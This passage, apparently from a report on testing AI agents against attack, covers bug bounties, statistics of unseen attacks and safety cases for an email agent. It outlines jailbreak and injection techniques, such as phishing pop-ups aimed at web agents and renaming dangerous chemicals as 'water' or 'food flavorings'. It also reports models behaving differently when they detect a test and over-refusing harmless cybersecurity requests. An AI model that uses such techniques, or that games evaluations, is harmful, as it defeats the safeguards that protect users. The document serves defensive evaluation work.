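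Anthropic describes its browser test as adaptive, and professional red-teamers wrote the attacks. However, the 129 environments contain curated attacks, and Anthropic doesn't state whether anyone refined them against auto mode. This matters because of what happened to the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. Anthropic argues that the two layers of auto mode fail independently, since one checks what comes in and the other what goes out, but it reports only their combined result, which can't confirm that they fail independently.

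Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe one possible harder test in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. Their attacks are ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as one telling the agent that its session has expired and it should sign in again. The button leads to the attacker's page, but the screen doesn't show that address. The attacker knows how the defence works and can revise the pop-up for up to ten rounds. On average, the attacks succeeded 91.87% of the time across ten defence configurations for agents that see only the screen, and 91.99% of the time across 11 configurations for agents that also read the page's code.

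Zhang and colleagues did not test auto mode as a defence, so they haven't refuted Anthropic's result. Their pop-ups are also closer to phishing than to the usual injection, since the text contains no order that a filter could recognise as malicious. But that difference doesn't matter to a company whose agent has typed a password into a stranger's website. *FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, reports that the company's attacks succeeded on leading models from every provider, though PromptArmor has a commercial interest in such findings.

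Anthropic has made browser injection much harder, and a company that needs a browser agent has good reason to prefer one with these safeguards. Calling the problem solved would require at least a test in which skilled attackers target auto mode directly, with far more than ten tries, and preferably an argument for why attacks they didn't think of would fail too.

### Estimating the kinds of attack still unseen

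The straight line in the Gray Swan competition left open whether people were still finding new kinds of attack. There is a way to estimate this, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea that Alan Turing had during the war. Good–Turing estimation uses the kinds that have appeared exactly once:

chance that the next success is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total number of successes

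Suppose testers find 200 successful attacks on the email agent and sort them by strategy. Fake audit requests account for 90 of them, several other strategies appear a few times each, and 12 strategies appear only once. Dividing 12 by 200 gives an estimate that about 6% of further successful attacks would use a strategy the testers have not yet found.

To see why this works, suppose one of the 200 successes is removed at random. The other 199 would not have prepared the company for it if its strategy appeared only once, which is true of 12 of the 200.

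The estimate depends on what counts as a kind of attack. If every different wording is a separate kind, nearly every successful attack is the only one of its kind, and the estimate is close to 100%. If the company uses a single category called "the email persuaded the model", the estimate is zero. Grouping attacks by the control that would stop them makes the most sense. An attack is then a new kind only if it needs a new control, so rewording an old attack does not create a new kind.

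Good–Turing also gives trivial and disastrous attacks equal weight, and an estimate of 6% might reflect one common strategy that the testers happened to miss or a thousand rare ones. The estimate describes what the same testers would find next if they kept working the same way, and people with different skills might quickly find something new.

### How much reliability a test can prove

Suppose the company's managers would tolerate one leaked record every ten years. At 3,000 emails a day, that is one leak in about 11 million emails. By the rule of three, the company would need about 33 million test emails without a leak to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher. This is 30 years of its traffic, and the supplier will have replaced the model many times by then.

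Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described this limit in 1993, when engineers were debating software for aircraft. Regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so nobody could show that software met this standard just by running it.

Littlewood and Strigini also looked at the problem from the position of someone who begins with no opinion about how reliable a system is. In a simple version, this person considers every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely and then sees n tests without a failure. The chance that the next n uses will also go without a failure is

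(n + 1) / (2n + 1)

which is about one half for any large n. If the email agent handles 3,000 test messages without a leak, the company can give roughly even odds that it will get through its first day. Ten times as many tests would buy even odds for ten days.

This limit applies to what testing alone can prove. An agent may be much more reliable than anyone has demonstrated. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that evidence about a system's design could support a stronger claim, and the restricted database account provides such evidence. If the company can verify that the account has no access to other customers' records, it learns more about the risk of leaks than it would from several thousand test emails.

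### Combining a design review with tests

Littlewood and other researchers later developed conservative Bayesian inference, which combines a limited belief about the design with test results. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people could honestly supply them all. The conservative version needs only one or two beliefs and assumes the least favourable probabilities for the rest.

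Suppose the reviewers of the email agent are 90% confident that at most one email in 10,000 causes a leak, and have no opinion about how high the rate is if it exceeds that. The agent then handles 3,000 realistic test emails without a leak. How confident can they be that at most one email in 1,000 causes a leak?

The least favourable assumptions are that the good case is only just good, at exactly one in 10,000, and that the bad case is just above one in 1,000, where it is hardest to detect. The chance of a clean test is about 74% in the good case and 5% in the bad one. So

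confidence = (0.9 × 0.74) / (0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 99%

If the reviewers had started at 50% instead of 90%, the same test would have raised their confidence to about 94%. But the test can't make them more confident in the stricter claim of one in 10,000, so they stay at 90%. In the worst case, the true rate is just above one in 10,000, and 3,000 emails are too few to distinguish the two.

The method shows how much of the conclusion depends on the initial belief, and for a new kind of agent there may be little evidence for that belief. A bad test result can also sharply lower the guaranteed confidence. If one test email causes a leak, the least favourable assumption is that the "good case" meant an agent that never leaks. The leak rules this out, and the guaranteed confidence falls to zero unless the reviewers can justify some further belief.

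### Attackers do not choose at random

All these calculations assume that future use will resemble the test. For ordinary mail, the company can roughly meet this assumption by testing the agent on a random sample of last year's messages. It can then reasonably estimate how often the agent will confuse two customers with the same name, since nobody is trying to make such mistakes more common.

Suppose a company tests an AI agent on 3,000 emails, drawn from a pool in which one in 100,000 would cause a leak. The test has a 97% chance of finding nothing. In ordinary use, the agent would leak something about once a month. But an attacker who discovers an email that causes a leak can send it again, and it will probably work again. That attacker's success rate is close to 100%, even though the test was fair and the company did the arithmetic correctly.

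Even an unusually careful test can miss attacks that would succeed after release. Hiring skilled attackers makes the test more realistic, but real attackers can work for longer, share what they find and study the defence once it is released. The test's failure rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeeded, so an attacker can still break a system with a low rate by finding one attack that works.

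The model can also behave differently in a test than in real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026), cites figures from the system card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit of that model, Anthropic's reviewing system found internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. The audits did not test prompt injection, and cheema objects that Anthropic says little about which way the awareness changed behaviour, or by how much. If models are more cautious with strange emails in tests than in real use, published success rates for prompt injection are too low.

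OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its tests of whether the model behaves as intended "does not establish reliability across settings".

For the email agent, the record that the responsible manager signs should therefore treat accidents and attacks differently. The company can estimate how often accidents will happen, with a margin of error based on the size of its test. For attacks, it should assume that someone persistent will eventually mislead the model, and use the success rate to estimate how much effort that takes. If one attempt in 500 works, an attacker will typically need to send hundreds of emails, which the company can notice if someone is watching for them and the attacker has not practised on another company's agent.

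## Using bug bounties as evidence

The email company's own testers know how the agent is meant to work and may all think of similar attacks. A bug bounty, a standing or time-limited offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws, brings in people with different skills and a reason to keep trying. Companies usually run bounties to find and fix flaws, but a company about to release an agent also wants evidence that few serious flaws remain. To get that evidence, it has to set the bounty's terms before anyone attacks, because a badly designed bounty can end without any valid reports even if the agent is easy to break.

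### Designing a bounty for a release decision

Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026) describes a bounty with unusually clear terms. In August 2026 the hosting company Vercel offered to pay for ways out of the sandbox in which its customers' agents run code. An attacker had to escape the virtual machine or defeat the network firewall outside it. Vercel paid from $1,000 for a minor flaw to $50,000 for one that exposed another customer's data, and required a live demonstration with every report. The offer would end after two weeks, or sooner if the $1 million pool ran out.

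The email company could set terms like these:

| Term | Possible choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Target configuration | The exact model, filters and permissions it will release, frozen for the whole bounty | A change halfway through leaves two half-tested systems |
| Scope | Any email or attachment and, for some participants, direct control of the model's output | Real attackers ignore a narrower scope |
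| Success | The participant obtains a code hidden in a fake customer's record | Software can check the code |
| Price | An amount for each distinct flaw, by severity | A prize for the first find gives others little reason to continue |
| Access | Automated tools and unlimited retries | Real attackers have both |
| Duration | A minimum number of skilled hours, with a deadline | A week in which nobody tried proves nothing |
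| Judging | People who did not build the agent | The builders benefit from a clean result |
| Disclosure | Private until repaired, then public with hours and attempts | Readers need to know how hard people tried |

If the company pays only for emails that work from start to finish, participants will spend most of their time on the model and few will test the database restriction. Some participants should therefore start from the NCSC's worst case, with direct control of the model's output and the agent's tools, and try to get the hidden code.

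Attacks are harder to judge when success is a matter of degree, as with a jailbreak that produces a vague but dangerous answer. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, a 2025 competition with $171,800 in prizes, used judges from the British and American government institutes and hid the names of the models. Neutral judges mattered because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors.

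### Anthropic's trials of 2025

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports two trials of a defence against jailbreaks. The defence uses separate models, called classifiers, to screen users' messages and the main model's answers. In both trials, Anthropic was looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to every question on a list of forbidden ones.

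In the first trial, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype, using ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, but nobody found one.

The second trial was open to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight questions about chemical weapons. For five days, nobody got the model to answer all eight. Four participants did so in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had used a universal jailbreak. It considered another participant's jailbreak borderline, because that participant had to feed the model parts of an answer, and judged that the other two had not used universal jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

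The two trials tested different systems. The prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost a lot to run, so Anthropic replaced it before the public challenge. The new version's refusal rate on harmless requests was only 0.38 percentage points higher than an unguarded model's. The clean result therefore came from a system that Anthropic considered impractical, and participants broke its more practical replacement. This doesn't prove that the changes weakened the defence, because the questions and the participants also differed. In the public challenge, an automated grader also told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions.

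Anthropic reported 339 participants and about 3,700 hours for the public challenge, counting only people who got past at least one question. In all, 13,960 people tried it, spending more than 10,000 hours between them. The narrower count is the better measure of skilled effort, but a company that wanted its defence to look strong could advertise the larger one.

Judging the submissions also took time. The Decoder (2025) quotes Anthropic's Jan Leike, who wrote on 9 February that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Four days later, Anthropic announced that someone had found one. A release decision made on the 9th would have relied on a result that soon changed.

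### What an unclaimed prize shows

Finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours is still consistent, by the rule of three, with a rate of one per 1,000 hours. The public challenge produced one in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, a 3,000-hour trial would end without one 44% of the time, so the two results are compatible with the two systems being equally strong.

The same calculation also works for later tests. In 2026 Anthropic described a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++. Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts to break it over 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. For a test with one find, the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7. The last row of the table comes from the bounty for Fable 5, a model discussed below.

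| Test | Hours | Universal jailbreaks found | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype classifiers | 3,000 | 0 | 1 per 1,000 hours |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | 3,700 | 1 | 1 per 780 hours |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 1,700 | 0 | 1 per 570 hours |
| Fable 5's public bounty | 1,000 | 0 | 1 per 330 hours |

The later defences are probably stronger, but these tests give weaker evidence about them because people spent fewer hours attacking them. The figures also assume that every hour has the same chance of success, but a few people are far better at this than the rest. If we count people instead of hours, the first trial shows only that fewer than about one in 60 people like its participants could have broken the prototype in the time they spent.

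An unclaimed bounty can also indicate how much work it would take to break the system. Anyone who knew about the offer and could have broken the prototype with less than $15,000 worth of work would probably have claimed the money. Someone who values their time at $100 an hour would give up after about 150 hours, so the unclaimed prize suggests that nobody eligible saw a way to break it faster than that. This conclusion is modest, but it doesn't assume that every hour of work is equally productive.

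A bug bounty provides useful evidence only if people find the offer attractive. In the public challenge, Anthropic promised $20,000 to the first person with a universal jailbreak. If 339 equally able participants competed for that prize, each could expect to win $59 on average. Even the $55,000 that Anthropic eventually paid comes to only $15 per hour worked. Many participants must have taken part for reputation or fun. This makes a failure to find a jailbreak slightly stronger evidence of safety, since they kept trying after the money alone no longer justified the effort.

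A bug bounty can only indicate how hard it is to break the system the first time. A jailbreak that took thousands of hours to find may take a minute to copy, so once its finder publishes or sells it, others can use it with almost no effort. An unclaimed prize also doesn't show what people would do if they were barred from entering, distrusted the judges or could earn more by keeping the method secret.

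### Comparing models in a live bounty

A bounty can also compare several models under the same conditions. The Sonnet 5 system card describes a one-week bounty that Anthropic ran with Gray Swan in 2026. Experts attacked several models with prompt injections in 11 new scenarios, without knowing which model was which. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.19% for Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 to 14.29% for the most vulnerable model. It was 3.08% for GPT-5.5 and 6.66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

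Hiding the models' names kept participants from choosing an easy or famous target. Each participant could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, so nobody could raise a model's rate by sending reworded copies of a winning attack. Anthropic tested its own models without the safeguards it adds in its products, while the other developers' models ran as they do in production. The bounty is therefore more likely to understate Claude's lead than exaggerate it, but it did not test the configuration that a company buying Claude with its safeguards will run.

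The email company should look at the results for tasks like its own. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 tied overall, but tool use is the closest match to the email agent, and there no attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8, while Sonnet 5 had an attack success rate of 0.35%. Sonnet 5 did better on coding. However, the tool use results cover only four scenarios. If attackers could break half of all such scenarios, a random set of four would still contain none they could break about 6% of the time. The company shouldn't choose its model on this difference alone.

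### Fable 5's bounty

In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with classifiers meant to stop people from using it to break into computers. In the system card for the two models, Anthropic describes a two-part bounty, again with Gray Swan. The public part had received about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours. These attempts produced no universal jailbreak, but they did produce two jailbreaks that each worked on one of the simpler tasks. The private part received 2,000 submissions and produced no jailbreaks of either kind.

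Only the private part tested Fable 5. In the public part, people attacked Opus 4.8, which had similar but not identical safeguards. They had no direct programming access to the model, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they could not go back to an earlier point in a conversation after the safeguards blocked them. Anthropic discloses all of this and says it limits confidence in the results.

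Other testers had fewer restrictions. Anthropic's own automated attacker could go back and try again, and it got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short, mostly simple tasks. AISI tested the final safeguards and within a few hours found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about attacking computers. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps in a row, though not reliably to complete long tasks. AISI warns against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models. Its early jailbreaks might not have won the bounty, since participants had to get the model to complete whole tasks. Still, skilled people with better access made progress that no one would have expected from the bounty's clean result.

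Anthropic had expected its safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but had not promised that they were perfect. It had promised to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. In SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks called such protections "speed bumps rather than barricades". Both descriptions treat the safeguards as making attacks slower and harder. A bounty is much better at testing this than at testing whether a system is unbreakable.

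### The dispute over what counts as a jailbreak

Shortly after the release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced that they had "liberated" Fable 5. They published screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, which they said they had obtained by using several agents together. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. According to Anthropic, Pliny had bypassed the model's own refusals, a known weakness of nearly all language models, but not the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses.

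If Anthropic described the answers correctly, this is a good reply to the claim that Fable 5 had become dangerous, but a weaker reply to the claim that Pliny had bypassed a safeguard, because a model's refusals are also a safeguard. Anthropic was also judging an attack on its own product, and readers of the screenshots could not check which model had written the answers.

Within days, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 because officials believed that somebody had found a way to bypass its safeguards. This led Anthropic to suspend the model. Tarre (2026) reports in *Anthropic suspends Fable 5 & Mythos 5 after US order* that Anthropic had seen a demonstration and thought it revealed only a few already-known vulnerabilities. So the government and Anthropic disagreed more about how serious the model's behavior was than about what it had done.

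Anthropic later wrote that there was no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, and proposed one. According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards*, the framework has five levels and is based on how much ability an attacker gains, how wide a range of tasks this covers, how easily the method can be turned into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic also opened a bounty for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws. A severity scale would have been more useful before the release, when nobody yet knew whose claim it would favour. The email company can avoid this problem by deciding in advance that, for example, a leaked record is critical and an impolite reply is not a valid find.

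### Automated attacks on Fable 5

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study by the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, appears to contradict the bounty's results. Without any human experts taking part, one language model attacked others with 7,826 harmful requests, ranging from fraud to child abuse, and five other models judged the answers. An attack counted as successful if at least four of the five judged the answer harmful. Across two methods of attack, 426 attempts on Fable 5 (2.72%) succeeded.

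Only four of those 426 successes concerned cybersecurity, where the success rate was 0.28%. Most of the others concerned subjects Anthropic's cybersecurity bounty did not cover, such as misinformation. Franco's results are therefore compatible with the bounty's and give some support to Anthropic's claim about cybersecurity. But "no universal jailbreak" would have been badly wrong as a statement about Fable 5 in general.

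Franco later tested the next version, Fable 5.1, and the attack success rate rose to 8.19%. A simple persuasive rewording worked on the first try for 7.63% of requests, compared with 0.42% for Fable 5. Part of the increase may come from the attacking model, which Franco had replaced. Fable 5 had also left many more prompts unanswered, which may have lowered its rate. Separately, Anthropic had changed the safeguards so that Fable 5.1 permits some searching for software vulnerabilities. A company that switches to a newer version of a model should therefore treat the bounty on the old one as background information, even if the supplier describes the new version as a small update.

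### A bounty on production agents

In the bounties above, participants mostly attacked models in test software. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues, 2026) mentions a newer bounty for prompt injection against production agent harnesses, the software that surrounds a model in real products. The report calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far, though Abdulhamid and colleagues work for Reflection AI, one of its sponsors. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the challenge offered $300,000 in prizes and added new scenarios every week until 2 November.

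This is closer to what the email company needs, because attackers face the whole product. But Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than attacking chatbots did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to try. The best performer in the original contests was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking models. If people like this lawyer drop out, success rates may fall even if the agents haven't improved. A bounty's organisers should include an older agent with known weaknesses among the anonymous targets. If participants fail to break that one too, their failure to break the new agent is weak evidence that the new agent is secure.

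### How bounties mislead

Readers who overlook a bounty's narrow scope will misread its results, as could have happened with Fable 5. A narrow scope can also hide how much a defence reduces an agent's usefulness. An agent that refuses every request will pass any bounty that pays only for harmful behaviour. According to SC Media, a security researcher at IBM complained that Fable 5 rejected any request remotely related to cybersecurity, even one to read a blog post. The email company should publish the share of ordinary emails that the agent handled correctly in the configuration used for the bounty.

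A prize can also be too small to compete with what a criminal could make from the flaw. Pogorelec (2026) reports OpenAI's new maximum for exceptional critical flaws in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. The email company couldn't pay that much, but it may not need to. Suppose a criminal can make £20 from each stolen record. A flaw in an unrestricted agent with access to a million records is then worth £20 million, far more than any prize the company could afford. If limits outside the model cap the loss at 500 records, the same flaw is worth £10,000. Containment therefore makes the bounty more informative and the agent safer. This comparison fails if the same attack works on many other companies, because the flaw is then worth the total a criminal could make from all of them.

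Language models can now write plausible bug reports in seconds, but reading 2,000 of them at 30 minutes each takes 1,000 hours. Having another model review them is risky. In one of Franco's campaigns, the five judges confirmed only 15.5% of the successes that a faster automated scorer had flagged. One judge called 20.0% of the flagged answers harmful, while another called 66.5% harmful. Some answers began with a refusal and then supplied the forbidden material, so a reader who skims only the first lines would reject a valid report. The hidden code in the fake customer's record avoids most of this work, because a report without the right code is not a valid claim.

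The most discouraging finds are those the company can't fix as a class. One trick that worked in February 2025 was replacing a dangerous word with a harmless one, such as the name of a nerve agent with "water". Blocking the word "water" would not have helped. In later testing, the same generation of classifiers also failed when attackers had the model call chemicals "food flavorings". Anthropic then built a classifier that reads each answer together with the question, which cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but did not end them.

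The email company can fix a flaw in the database restriction for all emails at once, but it has no such fix for emails that mislead the model into choosing the wrong plan. It should pay bounties for both, but record the misleading emails as residual risk even after blocking their particular wording.

### When to stop

The company also has to decide in advance when the bounty ends. If it can stop whenever it likes, it will be tempted to stop during a quiet week. In the public challenge of 2025, five quiet days passed before four people succeeded.

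Suppose the company wants evidence that an attacker would need more than 200 hours of skilled work, on average, to get past the limits outside the model. By the rule of three, it needs 600 hours without a find. It could adopt this rule:

1. **Pass:** Participants who have proved their skill on a practice target complete 600 hours, nobody obtains the hidden code, and the judges have decided every outstanding report.
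2. **Fail:** One confirmed find ends the run. The company repairs the whole class of flaw and starts again from zero hours, because the repaired agent is a different system.
3. **Redesign:** After two failed runs, the company removes the permission that made the harm possible instead of adding another patch.
4. **Inconclusive:** If the deadline arrives before the 600 hours are complete, the agent has not passed, however clean the record looks.

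Without a limit on new runs, a weak agent would eventually pass by luck. An agent that skilled attackers break on average once every 200 hours has a 5% chance of surviving any one run of 600 hours, and a 14% chance of surviving at least one of three. Emails that only mislead the model do not end a run, but the company can count them towards its Good–Turing estimate.

Prizes alone may not attract 600 hours of testing. Fable 5's private bounty was so difficult that Anthropic continued it as hourly paid work to keep participants interested. At £80 an hour, the full 600 hours would cost the email company £48,000, plus any prizes. That may be more than the agent saves in its first year. In that case, the company could test only the database restriction and the program that sends replies, which it built itself, and rely on its supplier's bounties for evidence about the model.

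## Building a safety case that admits unknown attacks

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The email company may now have a threat model, a restricted design, test results and a finished bounty, but the manager who has to approve the agent still needs an argument that connects them. A clean bounty and a correctly configured database account are evidence for different things, and perhaps neither bears on the loss the manager worries about. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, under which the argument must hold "for a given application in a given environment". The company's case can therefore cover only the agent with this model, these eight plans and this database account.

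### From reactors to language models

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to British nuclear regulation in 1965. Other industries followed, sometimes after a disaster. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and since 1992 British regulations have required safety cases for offshore installations. By 2014, about three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks each goal into smaller goals and evidence.

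Under this approach, the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to argue that it has met that goal. This suits new technology that has no detailed rules yet. In 2024, two influential papers, one led by Joshua Clymer and the other by Marie Buhl, proposed safety cases for the most capable AI models. AISI started a research programme on safety cases the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks.

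A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause the harm, or that safeguards prevent a capable model from causing it. The email company can't argue that its model is unable to misread an email, but if the database account can't read other customers' records, the company has something close to an inability argument for the agent as a whole.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists the parts of a case in one modern framework, Assurance 2.0. In the email example they might look like this:

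- **Claim:** The agent can't read another customer's record.
- **Evidence:** A printout of the database account's permissions.
- **Argument:** The agent can reach the records only through this account, so the account's permissions settle what it can read.
- **Side claim:** The printout comes from the running system and not from the design document.
- **Defeater:** A backup server holds copies of the same records, and the agent can open them.

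A defeater is a specific reason why a claim or inference might be false. This one breaks the argument, although the printout is accurate.

Without an argument linking the evidence to the claim, reviewers can't see which assumptions to challenge. Authors tend to leave the argument out because the evidence seems sufficient on its own. Feakins and colleagues found this omission in a template by AISI researchers, which linked evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack.

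### A case for the email agent

Suppose the company's top claim is that, over the next six months, the restricted agent will expose no more than 500 customer records to people with no right to see them.

The database restriction should keep the number at zero. The case is about what happens if an attack that nobody has listed gets past it. For this purpose the company makes one in every 100 records in the database a fake. No real customer will ever write about a fake record, so the agent has no legitimate reason to read one, and any attempt sets off an alarm. The top claim then rests on four sub-claims:

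| Name | Sub-claim | Evidence | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Whatever an email says, the agent can read at most 200 records an hour | A review of the running system, and failed attempts by testers who controlled the agent's tools directly | One administrator password controls both the database restriction and the hourly counter |
| Resistance | Known attacks make the model choose the wrong plan in fewer than one attempt in 500 | Adaptive tests and a bounty on the exact configuration | An attacker finds the one email that works and keeps sending it |
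| Detection | A new attack that reads other customers' records sets off an alarm within 90 minutes at full speed | The share of fake records, and regular test reads | The attacker asks for particular customers by name and never touches a fake record |
| Response | Staff stop the agent within 30 minutes of an alarm | Timed drills, including at night | Staff decide that the alarm is false |

The argument from these sub-claims to the top claim is arithmetic. An attacker who reads n records at random avoids every fake one with probability 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at about 300 records. At 200 an hour, that takes 90 minutes. The agent can read another 100 records in the half hour before staff stop it, so

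300 + 100 = 400 records

This leaves a margin of 100. But there is about a 2% chance that the attacker gets through 400 records before the alarm, and the total could then exceed 500. The company should state this 2% chance next to the top claim.

Fake records also help against a slow leak. An attacker who took three records a day would have 543 after six months, and an alarm triggered by unusual speed would never go off. But the chance of reading a fake record depends only on how many records the attacker reads.

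Two of the defeaters require changes. OpenAI's on-call staff saw a security alert in June 2026 and advised that the test could continue, so the email company should have software stop the agent at the first alarm and let staff decide only whether to restart it. An attacker with a list of real customers' names is a harder problem. A program that compares each reply with the sender's account would catch many of the resulting leaks, but not if the attacker has fooled the check on who the sender is, because both controls depend on that check.

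The arithmetic also assumes a single compromise. If the company restarts the agent after each alarm, two attacks could leak 800 records. The company therefore needs a rule that the agent stays off after a confirmed leak until the manager has signed a new safety case.

### What survives an attack nobody listed

The company can find out what the case depends on by assuming that each sub-claim fails in turn:

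| Sub-claim that fails | Possible loss if the other three hold |
|---|---|
| Limit | At 100 records a second, 180,000 records between the alarm and the shutdown |
| Resistance | Still about 400 records, though alarms become more frequent |
| Detection | 4,800 records a day, or 868,800 in six months |
| Response | The same as for Detection |

Resistance is a claim about listed attacks, so it doesn't cover unlisted ones. The other three claims hold however an email is worded, because none of them depends on what the email says. The top claim therefore follows without Resistance. Any company can check its own safety case in the same way, by removing the claim about known attacks and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. If it doesn't, the case offers no assurance about unknown attacks.

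Resistance is still worth having. If some email got past the defences every day, the agent would spend most of its time switched off.

Limit, Detection and Response can still fail if someone finds a new way to attack the counter, the alarm or the off switch. So the company still has to imagine possible attacks, but only on a few small programs that engineers can read line by line, which is far easier than imagining every possible email.

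### AISI's example case for misuse safeguards

The developer of a general-purpose assistant can't count records this way when the harm would happen outside its systems, such as when someone uses the assistant to make a weapon. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at AISI, describe in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* how a hypothetical developer could instead use red-teaming results to inform decisions. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the problem as choosing metrics, and thresholds on those metrics for a given level of risk.

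The safety case's top claim is that the assistant doesn't raise expected harm above a threshold. The attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on an attempt. The safeguards include refusal training, classifiers, identity checks, account bans and a bounty for jailbreaks.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what the novice would need to know. Red-teamers then try to get answers, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model). This produces a curve for each red-teamer of answers obtained against time spent. The developer measures bans separately, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts produce little data. Instead of banning red-teamers, it tells them when it would have banned them and adds to their time spent the time that another team needed to get around a ban.

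Next, the developer turns the red-teamers' time into an estimate of risk:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. Safeguards change p(t). If a novice can make Q requests a day, r answers from the unguarded model take r/Q days. Getting past the safeguards takes an extra E(r) days, which the developer estimates from the red-teaming. So the novice reaches the same chance of success later:

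p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The developer calculates the risk with the guarded assistant and subtracts the risk that would exist without any assistant.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ten people a year start an attempt that requires 100 answers from the model, and anyone who gets them all has a 10% chance of causing £100 million of damage. Without safeguards, the model answers five requests a day, so getting all the answers takes 20 days. With safeguards, it took red-teamers 40 days longer. If 30% of attackers would persist for 20 days, perhaps only 5% would persist for 60.

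| | Time needed | Successes a year | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 0.02 | £2 million |
| Unguarded assistant | 20 days | 0.3 | £30 million |
| Guarded assistant | 60 days | 0.05 | £5 million |

The safeguards cut the damage the assistant adds from £28 million a year to £3 million. But the result depends as much on the attackers' patience as on the safeguards. If 15% of them would persist for 60 days, the guarded assistant would add £13 million. Nobody has a good survey of how patient such people are, so the developer must rely on experts' guesses. Clymer and colleagues call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They admit that some of its assumptions are false, but think a developer can make all of them conservative.

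### Keeping the claim true after release

After release, someone may publish a universal jailbreak. The 40 extra days then shrink to almost nothing, and in the example the added damage returns to £28 million a year. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer follow three policies:

1. **Test before release.** The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.
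2. **Keep testing afterwards.** Red-teamers continue for months, search the internet for new jailbreaks and can buy them on the dark web, as real attackers could.
3. **Correct the deployment within a month.** If the developer predicts that risk will exceed the threshold, it improves the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access.

To check whether a month is short enough, they simulated a sudden, total failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need a long time to finish an attempt.

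The developer's month starts when it identifies the problem, so it has about two months to notice. Someone who keeps a jailbreak secret could use up that time, which is a good reason to buy jailbreaks. The simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic because the publicity that alerts the developer would also alert attackers.

The email company can copy the policies but not the timetable, because at 4,800 records a day, a month's delay would expose 144,000 records. Clymer and colleagues leave harms that happen quickly as an open question.

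Their case holds up well against an unlisted jailbreak, because the simulation assumes that every safeguard has failed. It is weaker against an unlisted route to harm, because the developer claims that the assistant can raise risk above the threshold in only one way and supports this only with experts' assessment of capability tests.

### How Assurance 2.0 records residual doubts

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby want such weak points to be easy to see. Their *Assurance 2.0* (2020) asks safety case authors to search actively for defeaters and to write counter-cases, which argue against the conclusion, to reduce confirmation bias. The finished case records the defeaters they have dealt with.

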